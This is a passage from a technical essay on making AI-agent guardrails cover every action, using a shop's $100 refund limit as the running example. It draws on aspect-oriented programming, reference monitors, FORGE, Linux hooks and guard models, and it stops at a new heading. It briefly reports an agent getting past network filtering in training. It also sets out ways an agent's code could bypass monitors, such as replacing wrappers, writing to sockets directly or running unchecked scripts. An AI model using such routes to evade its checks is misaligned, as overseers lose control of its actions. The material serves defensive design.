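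Aspects helped most when a change concerned something that already had its own aspect. The first change in the table required no work in AspectJ because the distribution code was already separate. Aspects also helped when new functions needed an existing concern. When the researchers added the new queries, the number of operations that had to deal with persistence rose from 154 to 192 in the Java design and by one in the aspect-oriented design. This was because database errors in the Java version travelled up through every layer of the program, while an aspect caught them near the database. Similarly, if the shop adds a refund tool that the pointcut already selects, nobody has to write code for the limit.

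Changes that reorganised ordinary code, such as the user interface change, took about the same effort in the Java and aspect-oriented versions. Greenwood and colleagues judged that blocking updates to closed complaints was easier in Java, although the counts of changed code are close. In the aspect-oriented versions, they had to add hook methods, which exist only to give an aspect a join point, before adding the aspects themselves.

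Error handling is a standard example of a crosscutting concern, but moving it into aspects brought no improvement. Error-handling code often needs values from inside the method that failed, and an aspect outside the method can't read them. Researchers therefore had to create artificial methods whose parameters exposed those values.

Aspects also spread some changes to unexpected places. In Java, changes to the web pages stayed within the page layer, but in the aspect-oriented versions they also required edits to distribution code. When the researchers added new data classes to the Java version, they put the concurrency control directly into those classes. With aspects, they had to extend a central module so that it chose the right control for each class. This edit was smaller, but a developer who had read only the new classes wouldn't have known it was necessary.

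Over all nine changes, Greenwood and colleagues modified 72 modules in each version. They added or changed 32% of the lines in the final Java version, against 18% to 19% in the two aspect-oriented versions. These counts seem to leave out the code in new components, since one change added 29 components to the AspectJ version but only four lines by this count. Leaving out that code would favour aspects, which tend to put new behaviour in new modules. The final aspect-oriented versions were still shorter, at about 4,000 lines against 5,453 for Java.

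Counting changed code doesn't show how long a developer takes to find the right place to change. Adam Przybyłek tested this in experiments with students, published in 2018, and got results less favourable to AspectJ. Students took longer to understand the AspectJ version of a system than the Java version, and were about equally accurate. When students extended the system, those using AspectJ made fewer individual changes but did not finish significantly sooner.

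### Optional features and shared code

A software product line is a family of variants of one program, which differ in the optional features they include. *Evolving Software Product Lines with Aspects*, a slide presentation by Figueiredo (2014), summarises a 2008 study of two product lines for mobile phones. MobileMedia manages photos, music and videos, and BestLap is a racing game. The researchers built each product line both in AspectJ and in Java with conditional compilation, in which markers in the source code tell the compiler to include or skip a passage.

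The table shows how much more or less code AspectJ required in four releases of MobileMedia, relative to the Java version.

| Change | Components added | Existing components changed | Existing operations changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add favourite photos as an option | +100% | −60% | −86% |
| Add sending photos by text message as an option | +12.5% | −17% | −43% |
| Add music, so that photos become one of two alternatives | +19% | +25% | +68% |
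| Add videos as a further alternative | +62.5% | −59% | −57% |

As in Health Watcher, adding an optional feature took more new components in AspectJ but fewer changes to existing ones. Music was harder to add because every earlier product had included photos. To make photos one alternative among others, the researchers had to change the core of the program, and therefore the aspects attached to it. For the same reason, AspectJ did worse when a change targeted a feature that every product must have.

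Code shared between features caused a different problem. In MobileMedia, some code was needed if the product included text messaging or the camera, some if it included both, and some if it included text messaging and copying. Conditional compilation expresses each case with "and" or "or" in a marker, but AspectJ required a separate aspect for each combination.

AspectJ also lets advice attach only at join points, and there is none between two ordinary statements. One piece of optional code in MobileMedia was in the middle of the method `savePhoto`, so the researchers had to move the second half of the method into a new one, `proceedSave`, so that an aspect could attach to the call between them. Such splits, and the aspects' dependence on the code they attach to, made the AspectJ version's modules less cohesive and more interdependent than the Java version's.

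The shop could have the same difficulty with its tool for cancelling orders. If the tool takes only an order number, and its handler looks up the price and refunds it, a check on the tool call has no amount to compare with $100. A developer would have to move the refund into its own function and attach the check there, or have the check look up the price itself.

### A pointcut that stops matching

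Two of the nine changes to Health Watcher disabled existing pointcuts. After the researchers reorganised some code and added components, the pointcuts for updating records no longer selected the right places. This is called the fragile pointcut problem, and it arises because a pointcut describes code that someone else may edit without reading the pointcut.

Suppose the shop has ordinary Java code for paying customers back, with two methods called `refundItem` and `refundShipping`. Each takes an order and a whole number of dollars. A developer applies the limit to both through a pattern in AspectJ:

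```
pointcut refunds(Order order, int amount):
    execution(* Shop.refund*(Order, int)) && args(order, amount);
```

The pattern selects every method of the class `Shop` that has a name beginning with "refund" and takes an order and a whole number. Over the next year, her colleagues make four reasonable edits:

| Edit | Result |
|---|---|
| Rename `refundItem` to `returnPayment` | The name no longer fits, so the limit stops applying to items. |
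| Change the amount in `refundShipping` from `int` to a new type, `Money` | The type no longer fits, so the limit stops applying to shipping. |
| Add `grantCredit`, which gives store credit | The limit never applies to store credit. |
| Add `refundForecast`, which takes an order and a number of days | The limit applies by accident, so a forecast for 120 days needs a manager's approval. |

After each edit the program still compiles, and a test that makes a $40 refund passes with or without the limit. AspectJ's compiler can print a warning when a piece of advice matches nothing, but after the first edit alone the pointcut still selects `refundShipping`, so no warning appears. If the limit had been an ordinary line of code inside `refundItem`, renaming the method would not have removed it. With the aspect, no one has to remember to copy the check into a new method, but there is a new risk that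 an existing method loses its check.

A more stable pointcut selects methods by an annotation, a label such as `@PaysCustomer` that a developer writes above a method. The pointcut still selects the method if its name or type changes, but someone has to remember to add the label to each new method. In 2004, Christian Koppen and Maximilian Störzer proposed another solution for AspectJ, a tool that records which join points each pointcut selects and compares the lists before and after every edit. In the example, it would report that `refundItem` was no longer selected, and a person would have to judge whether that was intended.

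### Code that does not mention its checks

The colleague who renamed `refundItem` had no reason to think of the limit, because nothing in the method mentioned it. Robert Filman and Daniel Friedman argued in 2000 that such obliviousness helps define aspect-oriented programming, along with quantification. Quantification means that one statement can apply to many places in a program, and obliviousness means that the programmers of those places don't have to prepare for it.

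Obliviousness is attractive for a security rule because the developer who writes the fifth refund tool doesn't have to know about the limit, provided the pointcut selects her tool. But it also means she can't rely on the code in front of her. Suppose she writes a routine that calls `refundItem` with $240 and then marks the order as refunded. `refundItem`'s own code always pays, so her routine looks correct. With the aspect in place, the call can return without paying, and the shop's records then show a refund that the customer never received.

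In a 2006 essay, *The Paradoxical Success of Aspect-Oriented Programming*, Friedrich Steimann argued that aspects undermine the modularity they are supposed to improve. Programs are divided into modules so that people can understand and develop each one without studying the rest. If an aspect anywhere in the program can change what a method does, a developer has to search all the aspects before she can be sure about any method.

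Kiczales and Mira Mezini had already given a partial answer in 2005. A development tool that has the complete program can show which advice applies to each method, and the developer can then reason about the method as usual. They also pointed out that crosscutting concerns are no easier to understand without aspects, since a developer who wants to understand a scattered refund limit also has to read the whole program. Their answer works only if all the aspects are available when the developer reads the code. If the shop's security team adds an aspect next month, the developer's conclusions may no longer hold.

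Two other proposals give up some obliviousness. William Griswold, Kevin Sullivan and colleagues suggested crosscut programming interfaces, in which the developers of the main program and of the aspects agree on a set of named pointcuts. In the shop, the payments team could publish a pointcut called `moneyOut`, with the rule that every payment to a customer must go through a method it selects. The refund limit would refer only to `moneyOut`. If the payments team renamed a method, it would have to update the pointcut, but no one would have to edit the limit. Aspects can check some of these rules automatically, for example by reporting an error if any other code contacts the payment service.

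Jonathan Aldrich's *Open Modules* (2005) is stricter. Each module lists the functions and pointcuts it makes available, and outside aspects can attach only to those pointcuts and to calls that come from outside the module. The module's developers can rearrange everything else without breaking an aspect, which Aldrich formally proved for a small language. This is a drawback for aspects that enforce security policies, because the module's developers decide which events those aspects can reach. If the payments team forgets to publish the pointcut for store credit, the security team can't attach the limit from outside.

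### Two aspects at one join point

Aspects can also interfere with each other. Suppose the shop attaches two aspects to its refund tool. `RefundTotal` adds each amount to a running total for the order and holds the refund if the total exceeds $100. `Retry` repeats the payment if the payment service doesn't respond. Both use around advice, so one runs inside the other.

The agent requests a $60 refund. The payment service pays it, but its reply gets lost. If `RefundTotal` is on the outside, it records $60 and passes the call to `Retry`, which sends the payment request again when it receives no reply. The customer has then received $120 without a manager's approval, while the recorded total is $60. If `Retry` is on the outside, each attempt goes through `RefundTotal`, which holds the second one because it brings the total to $120. Each aspect is correct by itself, so testing either one alone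 would not reveal the problem.

AspectJ doesn't guarantee an order for two aspects at the same join point unless a developer declares one:

```
declare precedence: Retry, RefundTotal;
```

The aspect listed first wraps the others. The line that lists them is easy to write, but the developer has to know that both aspects apply at the same point and that their order matters. Four aspects have 24 possible orders, and eight have 40,320. Plugins that different companies write for the same agent can interfere in the same way, and perhaps nobody knows all of them.

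Yu expects this problem to be common in agents, because a single step often involves many concerns. Yu counts how many requirements, such as security or cost, each agent task affects. In the ZeroClaw framework, running a shell command affects three, and calling a language model affects four. Yu recommends applying the aspects at such a step in a fixed order. Checks of identity and permitted scope come first, followed by checks of the input, rate limits and budgets, then protection against failing services, and finally monitoring and the audit trail.

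This order prevents a forbidden call from using up the budget. But if each aspect wraps the next, a call that fails the identity check never reaches the audit trail, so the trail omits the attempts an investigator would want to read. Yu also wants the audit trail to record calls that exceed the permitted scope, but the recommended order would prevent this. A complete record needs two audit aspects, one on the outside to record what the agent requested and one on the inside to record what ran.

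### Scattering in an agent framework

ZeroClaw is also the subject of a case study that asks whether agent code shows the same pattern as ordinary software. Yu examined four versions of it from a single week in February 2026, during which the framework grew from 91 to 200 source files. The third version had 192 files and 129,040 lines, and the fourth, which supplied most of the measurements, had 135,651 lines. Yu searched the files for terms typical of eleven concerns. For seven of them, there are figures from all four versions:

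| Concern | Share of files, first version | Share of files, fourth version | Number of files, fourth version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error handling | 79% | 81% | 161 |
| Configuration | 50% | 64% | 128 |
| Security and authorisation | 51% | 52% | 104 |
| Logging | 37% | 34% | 68 |
| Checking of file paths | 31% | 34% | 68 |
| Retries | 30% | 29% | 57 |
| Rate limiting | 15% | 15% | 29 |

The other four are cost tracking, hooks, performance measurement and human approval. Each appeared in 9% to 21% of the files in the fourth version.

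The number of files affected by scattering therefore grew with the code, but their share of all files hardly changed, except for configuration. Security terms, for instance, appeared in about 46 files at the start of the week and 104 at the end. Yu infers that new modules follow the same patterns as old ones and that scattering is a stable property of the architecture. The figures are consistent with that, but a week is too short to show what happens when a project matures and its developers have time to clean up.

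Yu inspected samples of the matching files by hand and found that 80% of the files matched for security were relevant, compared with 64% for rate limiting and 32% for file path checks. Correcting for these rates lowers the counts in the fourth version to about 83 files for security, 19 for rate limiting and 22 for path checks. The concerns are still scattered, but path checks appear in roughly a ninth of the files instead of a third.

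Counting files also doesn't distinguish a file with its own copy of a check from a file that calls a shared one, a weakness Eaddy and colleagues noted in similar measures. For example, Yu reports that 32 of the 37 files that mention hooks are outside the framework's hook module, but a well-organised program would show the same pattern, because hooks exist for code elsewhere to use. Logging is better evidence of a problem, because ZeroClaw has a shared interface for reporting events and 68 files write their log messages without it.

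Yu's method can also reveal missing concerns. It starts from a diagram of the agent's goals and looks for tasks that affect both a function, such as running tools, and a quality, such as security. If no code deals with that combination, the developers may have overlooked a concern. In ZeroClaw, the method identified the audit trail and protection against prompt injection as gaps. The second gap is doubtful, because Yu also reports that the fourth version added defences against prompt injection to the security module.

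Yu built an aspect-oriented version of only one concern, the rate limiting described earlier, using reconstructions of eight functions rather than ZeroClaw itself. The reconstructions compiled and passed their tests. The line count excludes the shared aspect's code, which came from an existing library. From this one case, Yu estimates that aspects could remove 2,100 to 2,700 lines across the seven concerns in the table, which is less than 2% of the framework. The stronger argument for aspects here is that one implementation would replace three.

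Merging three implementations can change what the program does. The original check at ZeroClaw's gateway took a key as an argument, so it could count each client's requests separately. The aspect in Yu's example takes only a number of calls and a period, and Yu describes it as limiting calls per function or for the whole program. If it works that way, one busy client could use up the other clients' allowance.

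Rate limiting is also easy to separate, because the check runs before the function and needs little information from inside it. Error handling, the most scattered concern in ZeroClaw, is much harder to separate, and in Health Watcher aspects did not improve it. The saving Yu measured for rate limiting is therefore unlikely to hold for all seven concerns. Yu leaves the effect of aspects on defects and maintenance in agent software to future studies.

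## How can a designer know that every action passes the check?

The refund aspect can hold a payment only if the payment goes through a join point that its pointcut selects. Complete mediation means that no covered action avoids the check. Testing can reveal a gap but can't establish complete mediation, because a test only follows routes that someone thought of. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) made this point about "tiger teams", groups that tried to break into computer systems to test their security. No known team had failed at the time, but if one did, the owner could conclude only that the system's security was unknown.

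A designer who wants to know more has to argue from the system's construction.

### Three demands on a reference monitor

The US Air Force commissioned the study because it wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The main threat was a legitimate user who wrote a hostile program. Anderson recommended building such systems around a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs with a list of what its user may do. It has to meet three demands:

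- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It always runs. If designers exempt some programs, those programs become part of the security mechanism and have to meet the other two demands themselves.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can be sure that it works correctly and always runs.

The check must run even in unusual situations, such as recovery after a crash. If a harness crashes while a refund is waiting for approval, it may run the pending call from its saved state after the restart. If the recovery code calls the tool handler directly, the refund goes out unchecked. Stored approvals can cause a similar gap. If a harness stores a manager's approval and skips the check next time, it will keep issuing refunds after she has withdrawn that approval.

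Anderson applied the demands to GCOS III, the operating system of a large Honeywell computer. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check switched off, so the check did not always run. If the designers counted the operating system itself as the monitor, they had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions to verify, which was too many. Several teams had also broken into it, so it wasn't safe from tampering.

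An agent's tool handler is in much the same position as GCOS III. The guardrail checks the call, and the handler then runs with whatever access the shop's software has. If nothing checks what the handler does, its code is part of the security mechanism, and someone has to verify it too.

A guardrail that uses a language model to check actions can't meet the third demand, because nobody can completely analyse billions of parameters. The designer can still show that every action reaches the model, but not that the model always classifies it correctly.

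### What a designer has to prove about an agent

FORGE, the rule-based monitor described earlier, can guarantee that it blocks every action the policy denies only if the monitor checks every relevant action, and this is hard to show. Palumbo and colleagues call the required condition join-point coverage. The instrumented join points must include every channel through which a relevant action can reach the outside world and every place in the code that produces an event the policy depends on.

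For the refund limit, the first part means listing every way money can leave the shop's account. The list would include the four tools that give money back, any other tool that contacts the payment service, the shell if the agent has one, and any job the agent can schedule. The developer then has to show that each route passes the check.

Even when FORGE intercepts an action correctly, it can reach the wrong verdict if its graph is missing information. If a tool reads support tickets through code that FORGE doesn't instrument, the tickets never enter the graph. A rule against acting on untrusted text then has nothing to match, and FORGE may allow the action. A missing connection in the graph can let a violation through, while an unnecessary one can only make FORGE stricter, at least for rules that forbid things.

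Palumbo and colleagues list the places they instrumented:

| Place in the code | What FORGE does there |
|---|---|
| Functions that dispatch tool calls in the agent frameworks Langroid, LangChain and Google's Agent Development Kit | Holds each tool call until the monitor returns a verdict, and records the result |
| Methods for agent actions in the software of the τ²-bench benchmark | Holds each action in the same way |
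| Methods that send web requests in the Python libraries `httpx` and `requests` | Treats each outgoing request as an action of its own and holds it |
| Calls to a language model | Records the response as dependent on every message in the model's input |
| Messages between agents | Records the outgoing message as dependent on the incoming one |

The web libraries are on the list because a tool can do more than its name suggests. If the handler for an order lookup also contacts the payment service through `requests`, FORGE checks the lookup and then checks the payment request separately. To connect the request with the message that led to it, FORGE stores the message's identifier in a variable when the agent's action begins and reads it when the request goes out.

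According to the appendix on FORGE's implementation, these wrappers ensure that actions can't bypass the monitor by avoiding the framework, but this is true only for the libraries in the table. Palumbo and colleagues say elsewhere that FORGE doesn't cover code that writes directly to a network socket or to a program's standard input and output. The standard input exception matters for agents because local MCP servers commonly receive requests that way. FORGE can hold a call to such a server if the agent makes it through LangChain's tool dispatch, but a handler that writes to the server directly bypasses FORGE. Python's built-in web library, `urllib`, isn't in the table, so a developer who uses it has to add a wrapper.

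FORGE also records some connections by convention. It treats a user's message as dependent on the last message the user could read. If the user pastes a paragraph from a stranger's website, the graph does not record the website.

Palumbo and colleagues assume that the instrumentation, the graph and the monitor are intact. They exclude policies that permit actions which could compromise these parts, such as editing the policy itself. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an agent that may write to any file on the machine where FORGE runs. FORGE's policy engine does verify the user's credentials itself, so a compromised agent can't falsely claim to be acting for a manager.

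### Checks woven into a program

Anderson thought there was little chance of securing a system later if its designers hadn't built security in from the start. In-lined reference monitors are an attempt to secure finished programs. Before the program runs, a tool rewrites it to insert checks, much as an aspect weaver inserts advice.

Hamlen and Jones connected the two techniques formally in *Aspect-Oriented In-lined Reference Monitors* (2008). In their language, SPoX, a policy describes a security automaton, which is a set of states joined by arrows, each labelled with a pointcut. An automaton that forbids a program to send data after it has read a file needs two states. Reading a file moves the program from the first state to the second, where no arrow matches a send. If the program is about to perform an operation that no arrow matches, the inserted code stops it.

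Their basic procedure puts a check before each operation in the program and redirects every jump to the start of a check, so the program can't jump past one. The rewriter can then remove the checks from operations that no pointcut could match. This gives better coverage than wrapping a list of known tools, because the rewriter goes through the whole program. But someone still has to write pointcuts that select the right operations.

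Hamlen and Jones tested a prototype on RSSOwl, a news reader written in Java. The policy barred the program from opening a new outgoing connection after it had opened a file in the Windows directory. The rewriter placed checks where the program creates file objects and where it requests an outgoing connection. The rewritten program stopped when it broke the rule and otherwise behaved as before. Hamlen and Jones point out that malicious code could still get around the policy by opening a file through a Java library method that the policy's pointcuts don't select. The rewriter enforced the policy as written, but the policy didn't list every way to open a file.

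They noticed no slowdown in RSSOwl. In a deliberately extreme test, they inserted a check at every floating-point multiplication in a set of numerical programs, which cut their speed by 76% on average. An agent makes far fewer tool calls than a numerical program makes multiplications, so a simple check on each call rarely slows the agent enough to justify leaving the check out.

The basic procedure may fail if a program changes its own code while running, because new code has no checks in it. It may also fail if several parts of the program run at once. Hamlen and Jones suggest rewriting new code as it loads and running each check and its operation as one uninterrupted step, but their prototype did neither. The first limit is serious for agents, since a coding agent routinely writes and runs new programs.

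Weaving also makes Anderson's third demand harder to meet. Hamlen, Jones and Sridhar warn in *Aspect-Oriented Runtime Monitor Certification* that the complexity of the monitor and the weaving process can cause vulnerabilities. They propose a separate verifier that checks the woven program against the policy. Users then have to trust the verifier but not the weaver, so a weaving mistake leads to a rejected program instead of a hidden gap.

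### Missing checks in the Linux kernel

Linux developers faced the same coverage problem in the early 2000s. The Linux Security Modules framework adds hooks to the kernel, the core of the operating system. At each hook, a security module chosen by the administrator allows or denies an operation. If a developer forgets a hook, no module can check the operation it would have covered, however good the module's policy is.

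Ordinary programs reach the kernel through system calls, such as the one for reading a file, so checks at this boundary would cover every operation a program requests. *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang, 2002) explains why the framework places its checks, called hooks, deeper inside the kernel. A check at the boundary may approve a file by name, and an attacker can then put a different file in its place before the kernel opens it. A hook at the operation itself checks the object that the kernel is about to use. But the kernel's interior has no single boundary, so it is much harder to tell whether the hooks cover every operation.

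The shop's tool for cancelling orders can have the same timing problem if it takes only an order number. A guardrail looks up the order, finds a price of $90 and allows the call. A colleague then adds a grinder to the order, which raises the price to $240 before the handler looks it up. To prevent this, the developer can have the handler refund only the amount the guardrail checked, or put the check at the point of payment.

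Edwards and colleagues searched for missing hooks by observing the kernel while it ran:

1. They extended a compiler so that it added recording code to the kernel.
2. They ran the kernel and recorded each system call, each authorisation check, and each access to important data, such as files and sockets.
3. They looked for accesses whose checks were inconsistent. For example, if the same access in the same system call with the same inputs had a check on one path through the code but not on another, something was probably wrong.
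4. They sorted the remaining accesses into groups with the same checks, and a person judged whether those checks were right.

The method relies on most hooks being in the right place, so that a misplaced one stands out. For example, when a program read a file, nearly all the accesses had a check for read permission, but one had none. In that access, the kernel was looking at the file's directory to see whether it should notify another program of the read, and a person had to decide whether that needed a check. The search found three hook placement errors in the file system, which developers then fixed, and a fourth anomaly that led to considerable discussion.

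This kind of search covers only code that runs during the recording. Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, instead analysed the source code with a tool that extends type checking. They used it to check that the kernel authorised the variables in sensitive operations before using them. They found several potential vulnerabilities and showed that an attacker could exploit one. Source analysis can cover paths that nobody has run, but it raises more false alarms and makes it hard to determine which permission an operation should require. Edwards and colleagues therefore recommend using both methods.

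Both methods would also work for the shop. A developer can compare the payment service's own log with the guardrail's record of verdicts, and any payment without a verdict reveals an unchecked route. Unless she runs this comparison on test orders, she will find a gap only after money has gone through it. She can also search the source code for every use of the payment service and trace each one back to a check, but this won't cover requests that the agent later writes itself.

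### One command with many effects

A call to `issue_refund` has one main effect, which its arguments describe. A shell tool runs a line of text as a command, so a single call can do anything the machine's permissions allow. If the shop's agent asks to run `python close_day.py`, the guardrail receives only the script's name. The script might rename photographs or pay forty refunds. The agent may have written the script earlier with a file-editing tool, in a call that moved no money.

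The guardrail could read the script, but a script can assemble an address from fragments, download more code or start another program. Hamlen and Jones note that predicting whether a value in an arbitrary program will meet an arbitrary condition is equivalent to the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. A guardrail that reads scripts will therefore miss some dangerous ones or refuse some harmless ones. A correct reading also doesn't help if another process changes the script before it runs, so the harness has to run the exact copy that the guardrail read.

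Anderson made a similar distinction in 1972. The Air Force could then build a secure system that only answered database queries, provided that users could not write programs on it, but it could not yet build one for general programming. The shop's agent is closer to the query system, because it can do its work with a few narrow tools, and removing its shell makes the list of routes much shorter. If the agent needs the shell only to convert photographs, a tool that does only that can replace it.

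A coding agent needs general programming. Its designer can decide which commands need approval, but must also limit what those commands can do once they are running. That requires a check outside the agent's own program.

### In the process, at a gateway or in the operating system

The place of a check determines both what it can interpret and what can go around it.

| Place of the check | What it can interpret | What can go around it |
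|---|---|---|
| Inside the agent's process | Tool names, arguments, the conversation and its provenance | Libraries without wrappers, separate programs the agent starts, and code that alters the process |
| At a gateway | The structured requests it receives, plus any context the harness sends | Any other route to the same service with a valid key |
| In the operating system | Programs, files and network connections | Harmful requests over permitted connections, and operations without a hook |
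| In the network | Destinations, and the content of requests if it can decrypt them | Permitted destinations that pass requests on, and changes on the local machine |

A check inside the process has access to the most information. It can detect that a refund followed from a planted comment in a ticket, which an operating system cannot detect. But it is also the easiest to bypass or disable. If the agent can run Python code in the same process as the guardrail, that code may be able to replace the wrapper with a function that approves everything.

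A gateway runs as a separate program, so its rules are harder for the agent to alter. But even with the rules outside the agent's process, the code that intercepts actions may still run inside it. FORGE and AEGIS, for example, both still depend on wrappers there.

*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) describes a gateway design for agents that manage cloud servers. The model can only propose an action, and a separate control layer checks the proposal against the policy and the actual state of the servers before carrying it out. In the paper's own benchmark, the policy stopped 93% of unsafe proposals and a consistency check stopped the rest, with a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds. The formal guarantee assumes that all changes to the servers go through this layer. The benchmark covers only proposals that reach the layer, so it can't show whether that assumption holds in a real company.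 The assumption would fail, for example, if the agent could run a forgotten script that still has an administrator's password.

Their design makes some bypasses harder by giving the model only substitutes for the servers' real names and addresses. Only the control layer can translate these substitutes, so an agent that found another route to the servers would first have to learn the real ones.

Operating-system checks apply to every program the agent starts, whatever language or library it uses, so they suit scripts and shell commands. But like the sandbox described earlier, they don't interpret what an action means, so they can't distinguish a $240 refund from a $40 one. Network filters can't either, and they can fail even to control which destinations the agent reaches. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its agents had got past network filtering during a training run.

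A designer can combine these places so that each covers what the others can't, and the most useful link between them is often the credential the service requires. FORGE's monitor, for example, can add a credential to a web request after approving it. If the shop keeps its payment credential only at a gateway, a script that asks the payment service directly for a refund gets an error. The designer then has to show only that the agent can't obtain the credential and that the gateway uses it only after a check, which is much easier to verify than finding every line of code that could send such a request.

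The payment service itself can also enforce the limit, much as the kernel uses hooks to check an operation where it happens. The shop could ask its provider for a key that allows at most $100 in refunds per order, and give the key for larger refunds only to the approval system. The service counts the total for each order, so three $80 refunds on the same order can't all go through, whichever tools or scripts sent them. But the service can't detect whether a planted comment led to a $60 refund, and it has no control over store credit, which the shop records in its own database, so those cases still need checks closer to the agent.

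## Does a guardrail follow its policy when the policy is rewritten?

Complete mediation ensures that every refund reaches the check, but the check may still apply an outdated rule. Suppose the shop cuts the limit from $100 to $50 and makes a manager's approval expire after a day. How much work it takes to update the guardrail depends on where its policy is stored.

| Where the policy is | What the developer edits | What she retrains | What she retests |
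|---|---|---|---|
| Formal rules | The limit, plus a new condition on the age of an approval | Nothing | Every rule that uses the limit or an approval |
| Text that a guard model reads with each case | Two sentences | Nothing | The changed rules and a sample of the unchanged ones |
| The weights of a trained classifier | The written policy and the labels of affected examples | The classifier | Everything, including the threshold |

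Several research groups have found that a guard model's verdicts often don't change when its policy text is edited, even though a guard model seems to be the guardrail that needs the least work to update.

### Two edits to a formal rule

In a simplified version of the Datalog rules that FORGE uses, the new policy could look like this:

```
Valid(o, a) :- Approval(o, a, t), Now(n), n - t <= 24.
Deny(x)     :- Refund(x, o, a), a > 50, not Valid(o, a).
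```

Here `o` is the order, `a` the amount, `t` the hour at which a manager approved the refund and `n` the current hour. Lowering the limit changes one number. Adding the expiry takes more work because, as Palumbo and colleagues note, a Datalog policy has no built-in notion of time. The approval system has to record when each approval was given, and the harness has to supply the current time for every decision. The decision must also come just before the payment, because an approval can expire while a saved run waits.

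Once the engine has loaded the new rules, it denies every $80 refund without a recent approval. The developer can test amounts of $50 and $51, and approvals that are 23 and 25 hours old. An old test that expects an unapproved $80 refund to go through should now fail. If it still passes, the engine is probably running the old rules.

The limit also appears in places that the policy engine doesn't read. The system prompt still gives the model a $100 refund limit, and the message it receives when a refund is on hold may also contain the old limit. If the developer forgets to update these, the guardrail enforces the new limit while the agent keeps promising customers $80 refunds.

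### Checking rules that a model has translated

The shop's managers write their policy in ordinary language, and a language model can translate it into Datalog. FORGE's guarantee doesn't cover the translation. The model may omit a clause, add a rule the text doesn't support, or get a condition wrong. Palumbo and colleagues therefore validate the rules before using them.

They first check coverage, which means that at least one formal rule represents each relevant requirement in the text. A translation that contains the $50 limit but no expiry fails this check. They also check faithfulness, which means that the text justifies each formal rule. If the translator has added a ban on two refunds to the same customer in one day, that rule fails because nothing in the shop's policy supports it. A rule under which approvals lapse at midnight is wrong if the policy says "24 hours", but if the policy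 says "a day", the managers have to decide what they meant.

Static analysis then examines the rules without running the agent, and can find contradictions between them. If the developer leaves an old `Allow` rule for refunds up to $100 next to the new `Deny` rule, an unapproved $80 refund matches both. FORGE blocks the refund because denials take priority, so this mistake is harmless. A leftover `Deny` rule is more serious because it would override any increase in the limit.

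The analysis can also find redundant rules. For example, an old rule that denies unapproved refunds over $100 is redundant because the new rule already denies them. The old rule does no harm until someone raises the limit in only one of the two rules. The developer can also ask under what conditions the rules would block an action, for example whether an $80 refund could ever run on a 30-hour-old approval. Palumbo and colleagues caution that these analyses are not always complete for policies with fully recursive rules.

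None of these checks can detect that the managers wrote down the wrong policy, and they may also miss translation errors. FORGE's customer-service rules omit the instruction to make only one tool call at a time. A coverage check should find that gap, so either the check missed it or the researchers decided to accept it.

Some systems change their policy too often to validate each version. Palumbo and colleagues cite Conseca, in which a language model writes a new policy for each task while the system runs. A program can strictly enforce such a policy, but there is no formal guarantee that the policy reflects what the user wanted.

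### Relabelling and retraining a classifier

When a policy is trained into a classifier, no single weight holds the limit, so the developer has to change the written policy, correct or regenerate the training examples, retrain, choose a new threshold and test the result. Anthropic follows a similar process when it changes the constitution behind its classifiers. Any old conversation in which the agent grants $80 without approval is labelled "harmless", which is now wrong. If the developer adds new examples without correcting the old labels, she trains the classifier on contradictory data.

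A rule that approvals expire can require opposite labels for two identical transcripts, because a conversation rarely shows how old an approval is. Retraining the classifier can solve this only if its input includes the approval's age.

In *PolicyMem*, Bei, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to make trained policies easier to replace. Their system turns the text of each policy into a separate slot, a small set of directions in a language model's internal representation space. It then scores how closely a conversation matches each slot, from 0 to 1. Adding or removing a policy changes only that policy's slot and leaves the scores for the other slots the same.

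The overall verdict can still change, because it depends on a summary of all the scores. Bei and colleagues also train the system briefly on a few examples after adding a policy, and any training that updates the shared parts can alter the existing slots. The developer therefore still has to retest the old policies. The design handles a policy on a new topic better than a changed number in an existing policy, since a $50 limit and a $100 limit probably produce almost the same slot.

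### Guard models that read the policy

A guard model that reads its policy as text does not need retraining when the policy changes. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) presents a family of such models. It cites Air Canada, which was held legally responsible for refunds that its chatbot had mistakenly offered. Fixed categories like Llama Guard's do not cover this kind of harm.

To train DynaGuard, the researchers wrote about 500 rules by hand, expanded them to 5,000 with help from language models, and combined them into 40,000 policies. Language models then wrote a conversation for each policy. GPT-4o judged the conversation against one rule at a time, which is easier than judging it against the whole policy at once, as DynaGuard must. DynaGuard can give its verdict immediately or reason first. The immediate verdicts scored only 1.3 points lower on F1, which combines the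 share of violations a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct.

The test set has 543 examples made with more human supervision, and none of its rules appear in the training data. Llama Guard 3 reached an F1 score of only 13.1% on it, although it accepts custom categories. The 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard model did better than GPT-4o-mini. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models released in October 2025, also takes the developer's policy as input and reasons about it before giving a verdict.

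A model can do well on new rules without its verdicts depending on them, because many violations look improper under almost any policy. If an agent gives in to an angry customer and promises him a large refund, a model might flag the reply because it looks like bad behavior for an agent, without using the shop's refund limit. To find out whether the verdict depends on the policy, a tester has to keep the reply the same and change the policy.

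### The policy-flip test

A policy-flip test gives a guard model the same content under two policies that require opposite verdicts, and counts the pair as correct only if the model gets both right. For example, the model should allow an unapproved $80 refund when the policy limits unapproved refunds to $100, and block it when the limit is $50.

A model that ignores the policy gives the same verdict both times, so it is right exactly once in every pair. It scores 50% on single verdicts and 0% on pairs. A model that guesses at random also scores 50% on single verdicts, but gets 25% of pairs right.

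For better models, single-verdict accuracy only sets a range for the pair score. If a model gets a share *a* of single verdicts right, where *a* is at least one half, it gets between 2*a* − 1 and *a* of the pairs right. The share is lowest when every wrong verdict falls in a different pair, and highest when wrong verdicts always fall two to a pair. A model with 75% accuracy could therefore follow the policy change in as few as half of the pairs.

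The shop also needs test cases in which the verdict should stay the same. A $40 refund is allowed under both limits, and an unapproved $240 refund violates both. Without such cases, a model that becomes stricter about everything when "$50" appears in the policy could get a perfect score.

### Deleting one rule or moving it

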